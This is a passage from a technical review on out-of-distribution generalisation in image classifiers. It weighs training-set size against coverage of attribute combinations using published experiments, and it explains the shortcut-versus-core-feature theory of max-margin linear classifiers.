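In the JANuS experiment, each smaller training set also lacked whole sources of images, so either the smaller size or the missing sources could have lowered OOD accuracy. Experiments that train on random subsets of different sizes have a milder form of the same problem, because a random 10% of a dataset probably also has fewer viewpoints, backgrounds and rare combinations of the two.

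The answer affects which images a team should pay to label. If OOD accuracy falls because there are too few images, labelling more from the same source should restore it. But if the images are too alike, the team needs a more varied set, though perhaps not a larger one.

Controlled experiments mostly find that variety matters more than the number of images for recognising unfamiliar combinations, as long as there are enough images to learn the task. But a random subset may lose very little variety, so these experiments do not by themselves explain how accuracy changes when the training set is shrunk at random.

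### A grid that separates the two

Suppose a team wants to recognise four kinds of toy vehicle from four viewpoints, which gives a grid of 16 combinations. The team reserves four combinations for testing, one in each row and column, and divides the other twelve into groups A, B and C.

| | Front | Left | Rear | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | test | A | B | C |
| Car | C | test | A | B |
| Plane | B | C | test | A |
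| Tank | A | B | C | test |

Training on group A alone covers 4 of the 16 combinations of vehicle and viewpoint, or 25%. Adding group B raises coverage to 50%, and adding group C raises it to 75%. Every vehicle and every viewpoint appears in training at all three levels, so only the combination in a test image is new.

To separate the effect of coverage from that of the training-set size n, the team uses a factorial design, training one network for each pairing of the two. The entries below are the number of images per combination.

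| n (images) | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 900 | 450 | 300 |
| 2,400 | 600 | 300 | 200 |
| 1,200 | 300 | 150 | 100 |

Only the variety changes along a row of the table, and only the number of images changes down a column. A random subsample moves straight down the table if it keeps every combination, and down and to the left if it loses some. The full table can also show an interaction, such as extra images helping only when coverage is high.

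### More combinations from the same number of images

Madan and colleagues varied the diversity of the training images while keeping their number fixed. They trained networks from scratch to identify both the category and the viewpoint in each image, and scored them by the geometric mean of the two accuracies.

| Dataset | Images | Grid | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased-Cars | Computer-rendered street scenes | 5 car models, 5 viewpoints | 3,400 |
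| iLab | Photographs of toys on a turntable | 6 categories, 6 viewpoints | 70,000 |
| MNIST-Position | Handwritten digits in different places | 9 digits, 9 positions | 54,000 |
| MNIST-Scale | Handwritten digits of different sizes | 9 digits, 9 sizes | 54,000 |

With the number of training images fixed, raising coverage from about a quarter of the possible combinations to about three quarters greatly improved accuracy on unseen combinations in all four datasets. In-distribution accuracy fell somewhat, because the network had more kinds of image to learn and fewer examples of each.

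Higher coverage also makes it more likely that some training viewpoint is close to the test viewpoint. To check whether this explained the gain, the researchers started with the closest viewpoints and added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the unseen combinations still rose.

Accuracy on unseen combinations stopped improving at 3,400 training images for the car dataset and 70,000 for the toy dataset, so more images helped only up to a point. The experiment used these training set sizes for that reason, which means it compares coverage levels only where more images no longer help. It can't show how much coverage matters when the training set is small.

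Results from a smaller photographic dataset with 64 combinations hint that variety matters more than the number of images. With only 1,700 training images, accuracy on unseen combinations was low throughout, though it rose with coverage. Using all 4,500 available images at 87.5% coverage did not raise it much.

### Units that respond to a category from any viewpoint

Madan and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the networks. Each unit in a network's layers computes a number, its activity, for every image. A unit that is useful for recognising cars from a new viewpoint should be selective, responding more to cars than to other categories, and invariant, responding about equally from every side. They measured these properties as

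selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest)

Here a is the unit's average activity for its preferred category and b is its average activity for the other categories, both on a scale from 0 to 1. "Highest" and "lowest" are its average activity for the preferred category at the most and least favourable viewpoints. The specialisation score is the square root of selectivity times invariance.

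A hypothetical unit has an average activity of 0.8 for cars and 0.2 for everything else, and its activity for cars ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 across viewpoints. Its selectivity is 0.6, its invariance 0.8 and its specialisation 0.69. A second hypothetical unit responds at 1.0 to cars from the front and at 0.1 to everything else, including cars from the other three sides, so it would not help to recognise a car seen from a new side. Its selectivity is almost as high as the first unit's, at 0.53, but its invariance is 0.1 and its specialisation only 0.23.

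The typical specialisation score in the last convolutional layer rose with coverage, as did accuracy on unseen combinations. The score was also higher when two separate networks handled category and viewpoint than when one network did both. The separate networks were much more accurate on unseen combinations, although the shared one did slightly better on ID images. These results fit the explanation well, but they are correlational, and Madan and colleagues acknowledge that networks might generalise in other ways.

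### A wider range of camera positions

In *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network Generalization and Robustness*, Luo and Müller (2025) varied how far a virtual camera could move around 1,544 three-dimensional objects from 32 categories. They rendered four training sets of about 185,000 images each and trained one ResNet-18 from scratch on each.

| Camera range in training | Accuracy at unseen viewpoints |
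|---|---|
| One fixed position | 15.6% |
| Narrow range | 28.9% |
| Wide range | 62.2% |
| All positions | 90.3% |

ID accuracy instead fell, from 99.3% for the fixed camera to 93.0% for the full range. A network trained on all positions has no unseen viewpoints, so the last row of the table is not a real OOD result. Only the other three rows can be compared fairly, and their OOD accuracies still differ by a large margin.

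The four sets contain the same number of images but differ in how many are distinct. Each object appears 30 times in each of four virtual scenes. In the fixed-camera set, those 30 images are nearly identical because the camera shifts only slightly between them. That set therefore has roughly 6,200 distinct images, one for each object in each scene. Some of its disadvantage could come from this repetition as well as from the missing viewpoints.

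Luo and Müller also report that varied viewpoints make networks more robust to corrupted images, but in their results this holds only for unfamiliar viewpoints. Under mild corruption, the full-range network scored 34.4% on the OOD images and the fixed-camera network scored 7.6%. On each network's own ID viewpoints, the fixed-camera network did better, scoring 62.7% against the full-range network's 37.1%.

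Of these training sets, the one with the highest in-distribution (ID) accuracy is the worst for new viewpoints. ID accuracy is misleading here because a more varied training set comes with a more varied, harder ID test. When the training set is shrunk by random sampling, the ID test stays the same, so a loss of variety would not raise ID accuracy by making the test easier.

Training length can also affect accuracy on unfamiliar viewpoints. Sakai and colleagues, in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization…* (2022), found that networks can fail on new orientations even with many training examples, and that it helps to keep training long after ID accuracy has levelled off. If a sweep over training-set size fixes the number of epochs, smaller sets get fewer training updates, which could lower OOD accuracy even when variety stays the same.

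### Four times as many images of the same combinations

Uselis and colleagues tested both directions of the grid on drawn shapes, coloured digits and rendered scenes. Each image has two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape, with v possible values each. In training, each value appears with only k values of the other attribute. The training set therefore contains v·k of the grid's v² combinations, so coverage is k/v.

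They first trained networks on attributes with three values each, pairing each value with two of the other attribute's three values, so that training covered 67% of the combinations. In-distribution accuracy was close to 100%. On unseen combinations, accuracy at naming the digit in coloured-digit images fell by about 78%. Accuracy fell much less for other attributes, such as the orientation of a drawn shape, where it fell by only 3%.

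One experiment tested the effect of more images by reducing k to 1 and increasing the number of images, n, from 7,500 to 30,000 on two datasets and up to 120,000 on two others. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60–80% below in-distribution accuracy.

This result is less general than it looks. If each colour is paired with only one shape, the training set might contain only red squares, blue circles and green triangles. A network could then name both attributes of these images perfectly by looking only at colour, but it would call a red circle a square. More images of the same combinations cannot show which property each label refers to, so it is not surprising that they did not help. The smallest training set also had 2,500 images per combination, far more than a team short of labels would have.

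Accuracy on unseen combinations rose when Uselis and colleagues paired each colour or shape with more partners in training, and also when they added more colours or shapes while leaving out only one partner for each. The second experiment kept the total number of images fixed but increased coverage, the share of possible combinations included in training. Leaving out one partner gives 67% coverage with three values and 90% with ten. Part of the benefit of having more colours or shapes therefore comes from higher coverage.

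### Features that add up

To see why coverage helps, Uselis and colleagues examined the features, the list of numbers that a network computes for an image just before it picks a label. They measured two properties. An attribute is decodable if a simple linear classifier can read it from the features after training on images of all combinations. The features are additive if the features of a red square are close to a "red" part plus a "square" part:

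features(red square) ≈ u(red) + u(square)

R² measures additivity as the share of the variation in the features that such sums account for. The results fell into three phases as coverage grew.

| Coverage | Accuracy of the linear classifier | Additivity | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Weak | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | Partial | 60–80% |
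| Above 75% | About 100% | Strong (R² above 0.8) | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the features contain enough information to identify both attributes, but the network still makes many mistakes on unseen combinations. The features of a new combination can fall in an unexpected place, where the network's final layer assigns the wrong label. Additive features avoid this because their position is predictable.

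An example with three colours and three shapes shows how. Suppose the training set contains red squares, red circles, blue circles, blue triangles, green triangles and green squares, so each value has two partners. No image shows a blue square. If the features are exactly additive, then

features(blue square) = features(red square) − features(red circle) + features(blue circle)

The first two terms give the difference between a square and a circle, and adding that difference to a blue circle gives a blue square. The other missing combinations can be derived the same way because the six training combinations form a chain in which each shares a value with the next. If each value had only one partner, no two combinations would share a value, so subtracting one from another could not isolate a change in shape or color.

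Uselis and colleagues prove more generally that if the features are additive and the parts for different values are as independent as they can be, seeing each value with two partners is enough to train a linear classifier that is right on every unseen combination. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means training on 20 of the 100 combinations.

The proof assumes that the features are already additive, including for combinations the network was never trained on. It does not show that training on 20 combinations would produce such features. In the experiments, networks trained from scratch became strongly additive only when coverage was above 75%. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a team that puts a new classifier on a pre-trained network than to one that trains from scratch.

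### Are pre-trained features additive?

The features of these pre-trained networks are partly additive. Uselis and colleagues estimated the part that each attribute value contributes from its combinations with two other values, using the features of CLIP, two versions of DINO and a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. The best network for each dataset exceeded 90% accuracy on unseen combinations for at least one attribute, but none did so for every attribute. CLIP was best at colours, while the newer DINO was best at shape, size and orientation. When they trained more flexible classifiers on the same features, all four networks beat a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and still improved as coverage rose.

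In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that a network needs additive features to generalise to unseen combinations of attributes if three conditions hold: the final classifier is linear, it labels every combination correctly after training on any permitted subset, and its predicted probabilities do not depend on which subset that was. Under these conditions, the parts of the features for different attributes must also be at right angles, so that changing the colour does not shift the features in a direction that represents shape. The proof covers attributes with two values, and real networks can meet the third condition only roughly.

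R² was between 0.4 and 0.6 for CLIP, DINO and SigLIP networks, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Networks with higher R² were also more accurate on unseen combinations when classifiers were trained on 10% of the combinations. This correlation may arise only because stronger networks have both higher R² and higher accuracy.

Variety in the pre-training images may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) found that, with 10,000 pre-training images, more classes improved transfer to new data far more than more images per class. Ramanujan and colleagues saw no such difference on iWildCam.

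### Varying both at once

The experiments so far don't compare high and low coverage at a small n, the case that matters most to a team with few labels. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of high or low coverage and large or small n in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, although their task was answering questions about images, not plain classification.

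Each rendered scene contained three to six objects, defined by properties such as shape, size and material. In two of the three rendered worlds, 20% of the possible objects appeared only in the OOD test, and the training scenes used 80%, 40% or 20% of the possible objects. A small network answered questions about the scenes using frozen features from DINOv2 or SigLIP 2. With 40,000 training images, the larger version of this network had the following OOD accuracy on DINOv2 features.

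| Share of possible objects in training | CLEVRTex scenes | MOVi-C scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.4% | 60.0% |
| 40% | 70.3% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 55.4% | 54.0% |

ID accuracy rose as coverage fell, as in the viewpoint experiments. Good features were not enough to prevent the OOD loss. When the answering network received the true properties of every object instead of image features, it reached almost 100% OOD accuracy on CLEVRTex at 80% coverage, but struggled to reach 80% at 20% coverage. The answering network, which learns from the team's own labels, therefore needs varied training data too.

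Kapl and colleagues then halved n repeatedly, down to 1,024 images. On MOVi-C, coverage made little difference up to about 8,000 images. Networks trained on so few images barely did better than one that saw only the questions. Increasing n from about 8,000 to 16,000 helped much more when coverage was high. At low coverage, accuracy sometimes levelled off or fell as n grew further.

Nearly all the networks did at least as well with about 16,000 images at the highest coverage as with 40,000 at the middle level. Kapl and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than sample size, which is true of the larger training sets they tested. Below 8,000 images on MOVi-C, however, the number of images was the limiting factor and extra variety helped little. This threshold varied with the dataset, the network and the coverage.

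The threshold also depended on the form of the features. Kapl and colleagues compared ordinary DINOv2 features, which have 256 vectors per image, with a compressed version that has about one vector per object. The compressed version generalised better when there were few images, little variety or a small answering network. The ordinary features caught up only with many varied images and a larger answering network.

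Image generators show a similar pattern. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that, with the training set fixed at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images, including more combinations of colour and shape consistently improved the generation of unseen ones. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), accuracy on unseen combinations dropped rapidly when the researchers either shrank the dataset or held out more combinations. These results suggest that both the number of images and their variety matter for generators, but they are only weak evidence about how a classifier would behave.

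### How much coverage does a random subset lose?

In all these experiments the researchers removed combinations on purpose. A random subset removes them only by accident, and one can calculate how often. If a combination makes up a share p of the images, a random training set of n images lacks it with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

A combination will probably remain in the subset if at least three examples of it are expected there, since the chance of losing all of them is then about 5% or less.

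In a dataset like Biased-Cars, with 3,400 images and 25 equally common combinations of car model and viewpoint, a random 10% of the images almost certainly includes all 25 combinations. Even a random 1%, which is 34 images, includes about 75% of them on average. If OOD accuracy fell when such a dataset was cut to 10%, missing combinations could not be the reason.

Real collections have many more combinations, and most of them are rare. The table below shows the expected coverage for three invented datasets. In the uneven one, the second most common combination appears half as often as the first, the third appears one-third as often as the first, and so on.

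| n (images) | 25 combinations, equally common | 10,000 combinations, equally common | 10,000 combinations, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | Over 99.9% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 5% |

In the uneven dataset, cutting n from 100,000 to 10,000 removes about two thirds of the combinations in the training set. The lost combinations are the rare ones, so the share of images with an unseen combination rises only from 2% to 18% on an ordinary ID test. On an OOD test that gives every combination equal weight, it rises from 14% to 72%. This loss of coverage could cause a transition in which OOD accuracy falls much faster than ID accuracy.

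Whether this happens depends on how well the network classifies unseen combinations, which the table can't show. A combination also counts as covered if the subset has a single image of it, which is probably too few to learn from. The number of combinations depends on which attributes one includes, so a dataset can cover every combination of animal and viewpoint and still lack most combinations of animal, viewpoint, weather and background.

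A team that has labelled the relevant attributes can directly measure how much accuracy is lost when combinations of them disappear from the training set. It trains one model on all the data, one on a random tenth, and one on a tenth chosen to keep at least a few images of every combination. If their OOD accuracies were a hypothetical 82%, 64% and 70%, the random tenth would lose 18 points and keeping every combination would recover six of them, so missing combinations would account for at most a third of the loss. Their share could be smaller because the chosen tenth also makes rare combinations more frequent, which may help even if the random tenth had not lost any.

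### Real photographs from a few locations

The best test with ordinary photographs uses images from automatic wildlife cameras. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, fine-tuned an ImageNet network on 13,553 images from ten camera locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from those locations and from nine new ones. With the images cropped to the animal, accuracy was 91.9% at the familiar locations and 80.4% at the new ones. The gap was wider on whole images, with 80.9% accuracy at the familiar locations and 59.0% at the new ones.

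They then varied the number of images while keeping all ten locations.

| Share of each location's training images | Accuracy at new locations (cropped images) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80.6% |
| 50% | 83.0% |
| 100% | 83.4% |

Removing three quarters of the images lowered the score by 2.8 points, and most of that drop came in the last halving. Even this drop may be partly noise, because with all the images this experiment gave 83.4% and the main experiment gave 80.4%. Beery and colleagues conclude that more images per location would not solve the problem of generalizing to new locations.

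That result fits the view that variety matters more than the number of images, but the next experiment by Beery and colleagues fits it less well. They trained on one, two, three, five and ten locations, and accuracy at new locations was stable beyond two, so adding eight more backgrounds did little. They expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten locations, which seems plausible because ten backgrounds are a tiny sample of the places where someone might put a camera.

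Testing at a new location also differs from testing on a new combination. In the grid experiments, every viewpoint appeared in training with some other category, so only the pairing was new. The background at a new location never appeared in training with any animal. High coverage of the training locations may therefore help little, and the number of different locations needed could be much larger than the two partners per value that suffice in theory.

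Lost locations would explain almost none of the drop in accuracy when these photographs are subsampled at random. A random quarter of the 13,553 images is about 3,400, and it would include all ten locations unless one had hardly any images. It could still lose rare pairings of species and location, because the species are unevenly distributed and each location has its own mix. But accuracy fell by at most about three points in total, so lost pairings cannot have lowered it by more than that on average, though they might have lowered it much more for a rare species.

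## Why would a small sample lead a network to the wrong features?

Shrinking a training set can remove whole combinations, but even when it doesn't, it could lower OOD accuracy by changing which features the network relies on. With few images, a network may be able to classify them all correctly by using a shortcut and memorising the exceptions. More images bring more exceptions, and at some point learning the core feature becomes easier than memorising them. Researchers have analysed this idea in detail for linear classifiers and derived a transition from the shortcut to the core feature, but only under conditions that deep networks and real photographs may not meet.

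### A model with one core feature and one shortcut

The toy example from Li and colleagues in the first section is simple enough to analyse by hand. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and d features:

- The core feature equals y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.15.
- The shortcut feature equals yB with probability ρ = 0.9 and −yB otherwise.
- The other d − 2 features are pure noise, with mean 0 and variance s² whatever the label.

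The noise features stand for all the details that distinguish one photograph from another. B is the strength of the shortcut signal. A classifier that uses only the core feature is practically never wrong, because the feature would have to lie more than six standard deviations from its mean to have the wrong sign. A classifier that uses only the shortcut is wrong on the minority examples, which make up 10% of the data.

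A linear classifier predicts the label from the sign of w·x, a weighted sum of the features. Training determines how much weight the core feature, the shortcut and the noise each get.

### Why training favours small weights

Logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise the average of ln(1 + e^(−y·w·x)), where y·w·x is the example's margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. No set of weights is therefore best, and the weights keep growing as long as training continues.

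The direction of the weights does converge, however. Once the weights are large, the loss on each example is roughly e^(−margin), so nearly all the loss comes from the examples with the smallest margins. For weights of a given length, the loss is lowest in the direction that maximises the smallest margin. Gradient descent provably converges to this maximum-margin direction, even without regularisation (an explicit penalty on large weights).

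One can also rescale the weights until the smallest margin is exactly 1. A direction with large margins reaches 1 with short weights, so the maximum-margin classifier is the one that solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ · (w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here ‖w‖² is the squared norm, the sum of the squared weights. Training ends up at the weights with the smallest squared norm that fit every example.

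### The price of each strategy

A weight of 1 on the core feature gives every example a margin of about 1 and the weight vector a squared norm of about 1. Some margins fall slightly below 1 because of the spread of 0.15, but small weights on the noise features can raise them to 1 while adding little to the squared norm.

A weight of 1/B on the shortcut gives each majority example a margin of 1 and adds only 1/B² to the squared norm of the weights. The minority examples then have a margin of −1, so each needs another 2 from the noise features to reach the same margin. The noise features of example i form a vector zᵢ with a squared length of about s²d. If d is much larger than n, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of zᵢ to the weights therefore changes the score of example i and hardly affects the others. This is memorisation, since it corrects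 one training example without helping on new ones.

The multiple that adds exactly 2 to the margin is 2yᵢ/(s²d), and its squared length is 4/(s²d). There are about (1 − ρ)n minority examples, so the whole strategy costs about

1/B² + 4(1 − ρ)n/(s²d)

This is less than 1, the price of the core feature, as long as

n < (1 − 1/B²) · s²d / (4(1 − ρ))

With d = 1,024, s² = 0.36, ρ = 0.9 and B = 2, memorising one minority example adds about 0.011 to the squared weight norm. The shortcut strategy needs a squared norm of 0.36 with 100 training examples and 1.34 with 1,000. The two strategies need the same squared norm at about 690 examples, of which 69 are minority examples.

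Under this formula, the threshold rises when noise features are more numerous or stronger, which makes memorisation easier, and when minority examples are rarer. At ρ = 0.99, it would be about 6,900. A shortcut with B of 1 or less is never favoured in this comparison.

The figure of 690 is rough, because 690 noise vectors in 1,024 dimensions overlap a good deal and memorisation is harder than the formula implies. If the noise weights must leave all the other examples' scores unchanged, the threshold drops to about 410.

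### A gradual change in weights and a sharp change in accuracy

The threshold compares relying on the core feature with relying on the shortcut, but the classifier with the smallest norm uses both. Since the norm adds up squared weights, two moderate weights give a smaller norm than one large weight that achieves the same margin. With B = 2, a weight of 0.2 on the core feature and 0.4 on the shortcut gives majority examples a margin of 1 with a norm of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the shortcut alone.

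The best mixture is easier to calculate if the same total noise strength (s²d ≈ 369) is spread over 100,000 features, because the noise vectors are then nearly perpendicular. In that case, the maximum-margin classifier has approximately the following properties.

| n | Minority examples in training | Shortcut weight ÷ core weight | Accuracy on new minority examples | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
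| 100 | 10 | 1.16 | 0% | 90.0% |
| 300 | 30 | 0.75 | Under 1% | 90.0% |
| 500 | 50 | 0.56 | 24% | 92.4% |
| 700 | 70 | 0.45 | 74% | 97.4% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.35 | 97% | 99.7% |

The weights change smoothly as the training set grows, including at 690 examples. But accuracy on minority examples climbs from under 1% to 97% between 300 and 1,000 examples, while ID accuracy rises by about ten points. A minority example's average score is the core weight minus B times the shortcut weight, so it changes sign when the ratio in the table passes 0.5. A gradual change in the classifier therefore produces a transition as defined earlier. With 1,024 stronger noise features, the rise would be less steep because the noise in each test example would add more random error to its score.

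The transition appears only on test data where the shortcut fails. If the shortcut works equally well in the OOD data, the model does not predict that OOD accuracy will fall first, which would fit the CIFAR-10 sweeps in *Accuracy on the Line*.

### When the core feature is unreliable too

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, analysed a similar model to explain why larger networks can do worse on rare groups. Their core feature is much noisier, with a standard deviation of at least 1, so it has the wrong sign in 16% of examples or more. A classifier that relies on it also has to memorise many examples. They prove two bounds on the squared norm, where L is the typical squared length of a noise vector and γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are constants:

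best classifier using the shortcut: at most γ₁² + γ₂ · (number of minority examples)/L

any classifier using the core feature instead: at least γ₃ · n/L

Both bounds grow with the training set. If the group proportions stay the same, the shortcut can keep its advantage over the core feature however large the training set becomes. The threshold in the previous model therefore depends on having an almost noiseless core feature. In the setting of Sagawa and colleagues, the share of minority examples matters more than the total number of examples. They prove that the classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong if at most one example in 2,001 is a minority example, the shortcut is reliable enough, and there are enough noise features. Without noise features to memorise with, the error on the worst group can stay below a quarter.

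In their image experiments, models that could memorise the training set also had higher error on the group they classified worst. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. The researchers gave rare groups extra weight in the loss. The narrowest ResNet had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training image exceeded 60%, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, a classifier with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while classifiers large enough to fit every training image had at least 42.4%.

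Giving some examples extra weight only slightly helped the large models. In the linear theory it cannot help, because the maximum-margin classifier depends on which examples are in the training set, not on their weights.

Sagawa and colleagues got a much lower worst-group error by training on less data. They discarded images at random from the larger groups until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all the images. The two networks had about the same average error.

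Training on a balanced set about 30 times smaller made the network more robust. In a balanced set the shortcut is right only half the time, and by symmetry the maximum-margin classifier gives it no weight. A random 4.6% sample of Waterbirds would have about 220 images, as many as the balanced Waterbirds set, but only two or three would show a waterbird on land, compared with 56 in the balanced set. These results count against the idea that a small training set is harmful in itself.

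### Two kinds of skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers use shortcuts even when the core feature is perfectly reliable. They began with a case where the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. In this case there are no noise features, the core feature equals the label y, and the shortcut takes the values ±B. If w_core and w_spu are the weights on the core feature and the shortcut, fitting the majority requires w_core + B·w_spu ≥ 1, and fitting the minority requires w_core − B·w_spu ≥ 1. The smallest-norm solution is w_core = 1 and w_spu = 0, however rare the minority examples are, so a correlation between the shortcut and the label is not enough to make this classifier use the shortcut.

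By contrast, a classifier needs a larger norm to fit a larger training set of real images. Nagarajan and colleagues computed many random features from images of handwritten digits and fitted a maximum-margin classifier to them. The classifier's norm grew as they added images, and the same happened with CIFAR-10. They suspect this is because larger sets contain more of the rare, difficult images.

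Fitting only the minority examples with core features therefore takes much less norm than fitting everything. They call this gap a geometric skew. It makes it cheaper to use the shortcut for the majority and core features for the rest. Let r be the norm needed for the minority divided by the norm needed for all the examples. For B = 1 they prove that

1 − 2√r ≤ w_spu ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the shortcut weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut in a test image then lowers the image's margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an image that had a margin of 1. If r is 0.9, the shortcut weight is at most 0.11.

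Whether a smaller training set has a stronger skew depends on how the norm grows with n. If it grows as a fixed power of n, r depends only on the share of minority examples and is the same at every size, so the bounds give no reason to expect a transition. If the growth levels off, r approaches 1 in large training sets, and only small sets have a strong skew. The norm levels off in the Gaussian model with a clean core feature, which is why that model has a transition. The theory doesn't determine whether the norm also levels off for real photographs, so that has to be tested empirically.

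The second problem, statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. At the start, every example has about the same loss, so the average update pushes the shortcut weight up in proportion to 2ρ − 1. The updates shrink as the fit improves, so correcting this early push takes an extremely long time. Even when the maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight, the shortcut's contribution to the score, relative to the core feature's, shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving this ratio from its value at t = 1,000 would take until t = 1,000,000. The theorem also shows that the ratio is larger when the correlation is stronger.

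Statistical skew does not depend directly on n, but it can affect a sample-size sweep with a fixed number of epochs, because smaller training sets then get fewer updates. In the skin-image sweep by Sgarro and colleagues, updates drop from about 12,000 to 600. If t simply counted updates, that drop would raise the shortcut's relative share by almost half. Training longer on the small set would reduce this effect.

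Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two skews with a control experiment. They made two copies of a set of images and added a shortcut that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. Then they duplicated the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Duplicates do not change which classifiers fit the data, so they add no geometric skew. Both a simple network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 still became more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut.

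Geometric skew also seems to affect deep networks. A ResNet's OOD accuracy dropped by at least ten points when the researchers gave CIFAR-10 images a line whose colour matched the class only in training.

### A classifier that models every feature

Logistic regression can reach a low loss without using the core feature much. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), by contrast, is a simple generative classifier. It fits a Gaussian of the same shape to each class and picks the class whose Gaussian gives the new example a higher probability.

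LDA, the second linear method in the toy example, hardly used the shortcut even with 16 training examples. Over 25 random seeds, Li and colleagues found that logistic regression also put more weight on the noise features than LDA did, as expected if logistic regression memorises more. Logistic regression needed thousands of examples before it stopped relying on the shortcut, well above the 690 given by the pure-strategy formula. This gap is a reason to treat the formula as a guide to what changes the threshold rather than as a forecast of its value.

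LDA's advantage depends on the core feature being consistent. When Li and colleagues raised the feature's standard deviation, σ, from 0.15 to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ID and minority examples. The reason is easiest to see with plenty of data, where LDA weights each independent feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. Up to a common factor, the core feature then adds 1/σ² to the average score, while the shortcut adds or subtracts about 2.2, whatever the value of B. The core feature therefore contributes 44 at σ = 0.15, far more than the shortcut, but only 2.8 at σ = 0.6.

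For unlimited training data and σ = 0.6, one can calculate the accuracies exactly.

| Classifier | ID accuracy | Accuracy on minority examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 97.5% | 84% |
| LDA | 96.2% | 63% |
| Core feature only | 95.2% | 95% |

The classifier that ignores the shortcut is the best on minority examples and the worst on ID data. When the core feature is unreliable, using the shortcut improves performance on ID data, and a larger sample does not change that. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regularised linear regression, in which some reliance on a shortcut can lower the ID test loss. The paper also extends its analysis to over-parameterised nonlinear models.

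### Generative classifiers on real images

To test the idea on images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, they added random noise to it, had the network predict that noise once for each possible class label, and chose the label with the smallest prediction error. The table compares this method with ResNets trained from scratch in the standard way. OOD accuracy in the table is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy at an outside hospital for Camelyon17, and accuracy in the worst region in later years for FMoW.

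| Dataset | Standard, ID / OOD | Generative, ID / OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% |

The proposed explanation is that once a standard classifier can use the shortcut to classify majority examples correctly and confidently, it gets little further training signal from them. A generative classifier still has to model the bird as well as the background. In a test on written comments, the signal from majority examples faded quickly for the standard classifier but stayed roughly constant for the generative one.

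These are large gains, but they don't show that generative classifiers handle small training sets better, because the comparison used only one training-set size per dataset. On Waterbirds and FMoW, both kinds of classifier follow the same trend between ID and OOD accuracy, so the higher OOD accuracy is about what would be expected from the higher ID accuracy. CelebA is the clearest case of effective robustness among the four datasets, while the Camelyon17 results are too noisy to tell whether there is any.

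The networks also differ in size. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest ResNet. Larger ResNets did not close the gap, so size is probably not the main reason for it. Another difference is that the diffusion model works on images compressed by a pre-trained network. When a simple compression method fitted only to each dataset replaced that network, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, while Camelyon17 accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. Pre-training may therefore account for part of the Waterbirds gain, though 61.7% is still nearly twice the ResNets' score.

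Generative classification is also slow. On the two-class tasks, the researchers used 100 random noise samples per class, so classifying one image took 200 passes through a large network.

### Shortcuts that are easy to pick up

In the linear model, only B makes one feature easier to use than another, but deep networks can favour a feature in other ways too. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They generated data from a core feature and a more available but less predictive shortcut, then measured how much more a model relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would.

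With 3,200 training examples, linear models showed little excess reliance. Adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear step produced excess reliance, and deeper networks showed more of it. The researchers also derived this difference mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, using several approximations.

This is consistent with the norm argument, in which a linear classifier favours a shortcut with a large B, because the two settings differ. Hermann and colleagues built their inputs from only two features, neither perfectly reliable, and added no separate noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions. Training a linear model on these inputs therefore did not involve selecting among different perfect fits. Their result shows that deep networks can rely too heavily on a shortcut even without memorisation.

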